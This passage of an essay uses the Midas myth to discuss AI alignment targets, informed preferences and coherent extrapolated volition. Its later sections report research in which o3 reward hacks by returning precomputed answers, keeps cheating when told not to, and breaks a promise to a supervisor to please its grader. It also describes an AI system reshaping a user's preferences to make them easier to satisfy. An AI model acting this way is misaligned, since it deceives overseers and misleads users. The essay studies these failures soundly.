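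Even if a machine allows for mistakes, it may expect the wrong kind. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain that researchers most often assume "Boltzmann rationality," under which people make random errors but rarely make very costly ones. In symbols:

probability of a choice ∝ exp(β × expected value of the choice)

A higher β means a more rational person. Suppose a machine applies this formula to Midas with β = 0.1 and the true values of granting and refusing his wish. A man who wants gold whatever the consequences would ask for the golden touch about 73 percent of the time, while a man who had overlooked food would ask only about once in 22,000 times. If the machine began with Bacchus's 10 percent doubt, the wish would reduce that doubt to less than one in 100,000. The machine would then grant the wish without considering the loaf.

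The formula implies that people almost never ask for something so harmful by accident, but Midas does. His error isn't random, since he would make the same wish every time until someone pointed out that his food would turn to gold too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the assumption because people's mistakes often follow a pattern. In Russell's example, a machine that assumed a losing chess player was perfectly rational might conclude that the player wanted to lose.

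A machine would do better if it also estimated what Midas believed about bread. But his behavior may not be enough to determine that either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the same choices can fit both someone who pursues their preferences and someone who consistently acts against them. The machine therefore has to start with some assumptions about human error.

### From instructions to interests

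These methods help a machine infer what someone wants, but its designers still have to decide which wants it should serve. Gabriel compares several possible targets, which give different results for Midas.

| Target | What Midas gets | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The golden touch, exactly as worded | The machine may be too literal |
| Intentions | The golden touch, if he meant what he said | People can intend something because they are misinformed |
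| Revealed preferences | Whatever his past choices suggest | People choose things that harm them |
| Informed preferences | Something safer for Ovid's Midas, but the golden touch for the miser | Informed people can still want to harm themselves |
| Interests | Food for both of them, if eating is good for them | Someone has to decide what is good for people |

Gabriel thinks researchers are right to try to close the gap between instructions and intentions, because a machine that understood intentions would avoid destroying property while doing the housework. But understanding intentions would help Midas only if he had misspoken.

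Revealed preferences are also a less reliable guide in unusual cases. Gabriel notes that people's choices provide reliable information only about situations they face, so it is hard to infer what they would want in an emergency. The same problem applies to Midas's wish, because no machine could have observed people deciding whether to accept a golden touch. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, although developers still rely heavily on what users choose or click on.

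A machine that followed informed preferences would avoid the mistake of Ovid's Midas, but its designers would have to correct the preferences they observe rather than rely on observation alone. Gabriel also cites David Hume's view that a fully informed person could still have any goal, including harming themselves. Designers might therefore have to restrict what the machine may do even for an informed person, such as the miser.

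According to *Position* (2024), a paper on alignment between people and AI, Gabriel thinks the best alignment target currently available is values, such as moral beliefs and principles. That target may be sensible for a machine that affects many people, but it concerns morality rather than well-being.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, proposed a much more ambitious version of informed desires in 2004. He begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. Like the buyer, Fred is mistaken only about how to get what he wants.

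Yudkowsky then applies the idea to everyone. Under his proposal, "coherent extrapolated volition," a very powerful AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. It would act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed.

Knowing more and thinking faster would be enough to save Ovid's Midas. The condition that we be more like the people we wish we were goes further than most informed-desire theories. It could even help a miser who is ashamed of his love of gold, because meeting it would make him love gold less, but it would not help a miser who is proud of that love.

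Requiring agreement is a sensible precaution for an AI that could reshape the world, because it stops the AI from imposing one group's wishes on everybody else. It is less useful for deciding what is good for one person, since humanity may have no shared view about whether a particular miser should keep his gold. The proposal is also open to Sobel and Rosati's doubts about whether even one person could become fully informed and still have a settled opinion.

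### When informing Midas changes him

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard informed preferences as a partial solution that works well when people are only learning more about what they already want. Midas is in this position when his loaf turns to gold, because he liked food all along.

The informed-desire remedy gives no clear answer when someone's values change and neither the old nor the new values are better informed. A machine could serve the person's current preferences, but it might then shift those preferences in undesirable ways. It could combine their preferences from different times, but its designers would have to decide how much weight to give each. Ranking theorists have the same difficulty with a king who loves gold at thirty and despises it at sixty.

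Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that developers are measuring the right preferences. Developers often train a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example ratings of how well each answer follows an instruction. A rater can judge an answer good in this way without judging it good for the user's life as a whole. A description of how to get a golden touch might follow Midas's instructions perfectly and deserve a high rating.

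Their alternative is to give each AI system standards suited to its role, which the people affected would negotiate. A general assistant, for example, should behave as a good assistant would, which presumably includes warning Midas that his bread would turn to gold. But the people who set the standards would still have to decide whether the assistant should help an informed miser, and they would probably disagree for much the same reasons as philosophers do.

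A machine that informs people can also shape what they want. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that AI systems can persuade people while responding to their preferences, so a system may become very good at satisfying "wants it helps to induce, intensify, or narrow." Russell similarly worries that a machine might gradually change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

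This could happen to Midas even if Bacchus told him nothing false. Suppose Bacchus's only aim is to satisfy whatever preferences Midas ends up with. Showing him the loaf is worth 8.5 on average. But Bacchus could spend the same effort describing how glorious golden palaces are, until even a Midas who had overlooked food wanted gold at any cost. Granting the wish would then count as 10 in both cases, so the average would be 10 − 1 = 9. By this measure, Bacchus does better by making Midas a miser than by warning him.

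Under Brandt's rules for informing people, Bacchus could not praise the gold, but he could still mislead Midas by choosing which facts to repeat. Bacchus could instead aim to satisfy the preferences Midas had before they spoke. This would remove the incentive to change what Midas wants, but Bacchus would again be satisfying an uninformed wish for gold.

Some writers would rather give machines a different aim. Ruan proposes judging AI by how much it adds to people's lasting ability to flourish. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, also want AI to support flourishing, which in current research includes health, close relationships and a sense of purpose. This aim is close to an objective-list theory, and it would give designers a reason to keep the miser fed. Laukkonen and colleagues recognize that it could become paternalistic, so they distinguish imposing goals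 on people from "consented guidance," in which users authorize a system to help them act on their own higher-order goals.

The prayer in the *Second Alcibiades* asks Zeus to keep harmful things away even if we pray for them. If Midas had said it, he would have consented to having harmful wishes refused, and Bacchus could have denied him the golden touch without imposing anything on him. A miser who was happy to starve would have no reason to say the prayer.

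### Whether current models are literal-minded

A machine could fail Midas because it doesn't understand what he wants, or because it understands and does something else. Older systems often failed in the first way. Gabriel describes a program that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners and went in circles collecting points without finishing the race. It had no knowledge of what a race was, so it could not have understood what its designers wanted.

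Language models understand much more, though not always reliably. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) tests whether a model gives consistent answers when people word the same request differently, and different answers when they want different things. Among five models from the Llama and Gemma families, larger ones usually did better, but the gains were uneven and often modest.

A model can also contain information about what someone wants without using it. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) studied messages from people who were sharing something they had made and wanted either recognition or criticism. In Qwen-3B, a small model, a simple classifier could tell the two groups apart perfectly from the model's internal activity, even with wording it had not seen before. Yet when people wanted recognition, the model responded accordingly only 65 percent of the time and otherwise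 offered unrequested feedback. Adjusting the internal activity in a direction related to the person's intention raised that figure to 98 percent. All six models in the main comparison represented the intention, but only three often failed to act on it.

Reward hacking is a more serious problem than unwanted advice about a birdhouse. A model reward hacks when it gets a high score by exploiting the scoring system instead of doing the task. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organization that tests AI models, describes a case in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program. Instead, o3 wrote code that found and returned the correct answer the scoring system had already calculated. When METR asked whether this plan fitted the user's intention, o3 answered "no" 10 times out of 10.

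METR also tried changing the instructions on another task. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces the results:

| Addition to the instructions | Share of runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help research on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

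METR ran each version only 20 times, so the differences between them may be due to chance. But o3 usually cheated even when explicitly told not to, which a model that took instructions literally would not have done.

METR chose a task on which o3 cheated often, so these rates are not typical. Across a broader set of tasks, METR found reward hacking in only 0.7 percent of runs. On some tasks, o3 reliably answered that its actions did fit the user's intentions. METR also acknowledges that a model might treat a test as a game in which unconventional solutions are welcome.

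Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for a more general cause. During training, an automatic grader scores a model's answers, and the model may learn to pursue the grader's approval instead of what its developers want. The two usually go together, so the researchers separated them in four steps:

1. They took versions of o3 from different stages of a training run that had not included safety training.
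2. They trained one copy of each on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty.
3. They trained another copy on documents in which the grader and the leaders had swapped preferences.
4. They gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish only by breaking the promise.

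| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke its promise when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version mostly followed the grader in both conditions. When the grader rewarded honesty, this version usually kept its promise, even though OpenAI's leaders supposedly wanted the task finished. It had broken the promise about 87 percent of the time before receiving either set of documents, so the result mainly showed that it would become honest if it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

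The researchers found a similar pattern when a model had to decide whether to falsify a report. They also tested harmless preferences about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over the training run, the models increasingly chose what the grader favored over what users or developers wanted, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. In one example from late in training, the model's written reasoning included both that OpenAI's leaders would object to a broken promise and that the grader would run tests. The model then broke the promise.

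This is fairly good evidence that a model can represent what its developers want and still act on something else. But it comes from a single training run of a model that is no longer current, and users never received these versions. Højmark and colleagues mostly used short coding tasks, and the invented documents may have changed the models in unintended ways.

More recent models still cheat. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model it tested in June, than in any other public model it had run with the same software. Rogero finds mixed results on whether more capable models cheat more often. These counts don't always distinguish models that misunderstood what the user meant from models that chose to ignore it. NIST, the US standards agency, counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood that intent.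 This is reasonable for a test score, because the score is misleading either way.

The distinction matters more for Midas, because showing him a loaf would help only if the machine acted on his reaction. Bacchus tries to give Midas what he asked for, but the late version of o3 behaved more like a god who grants whatever he thinks will please Jupiter. Such a god might learn what an informed Midas would want and still turn the bread to gold if he thought Jupiter preferred it.
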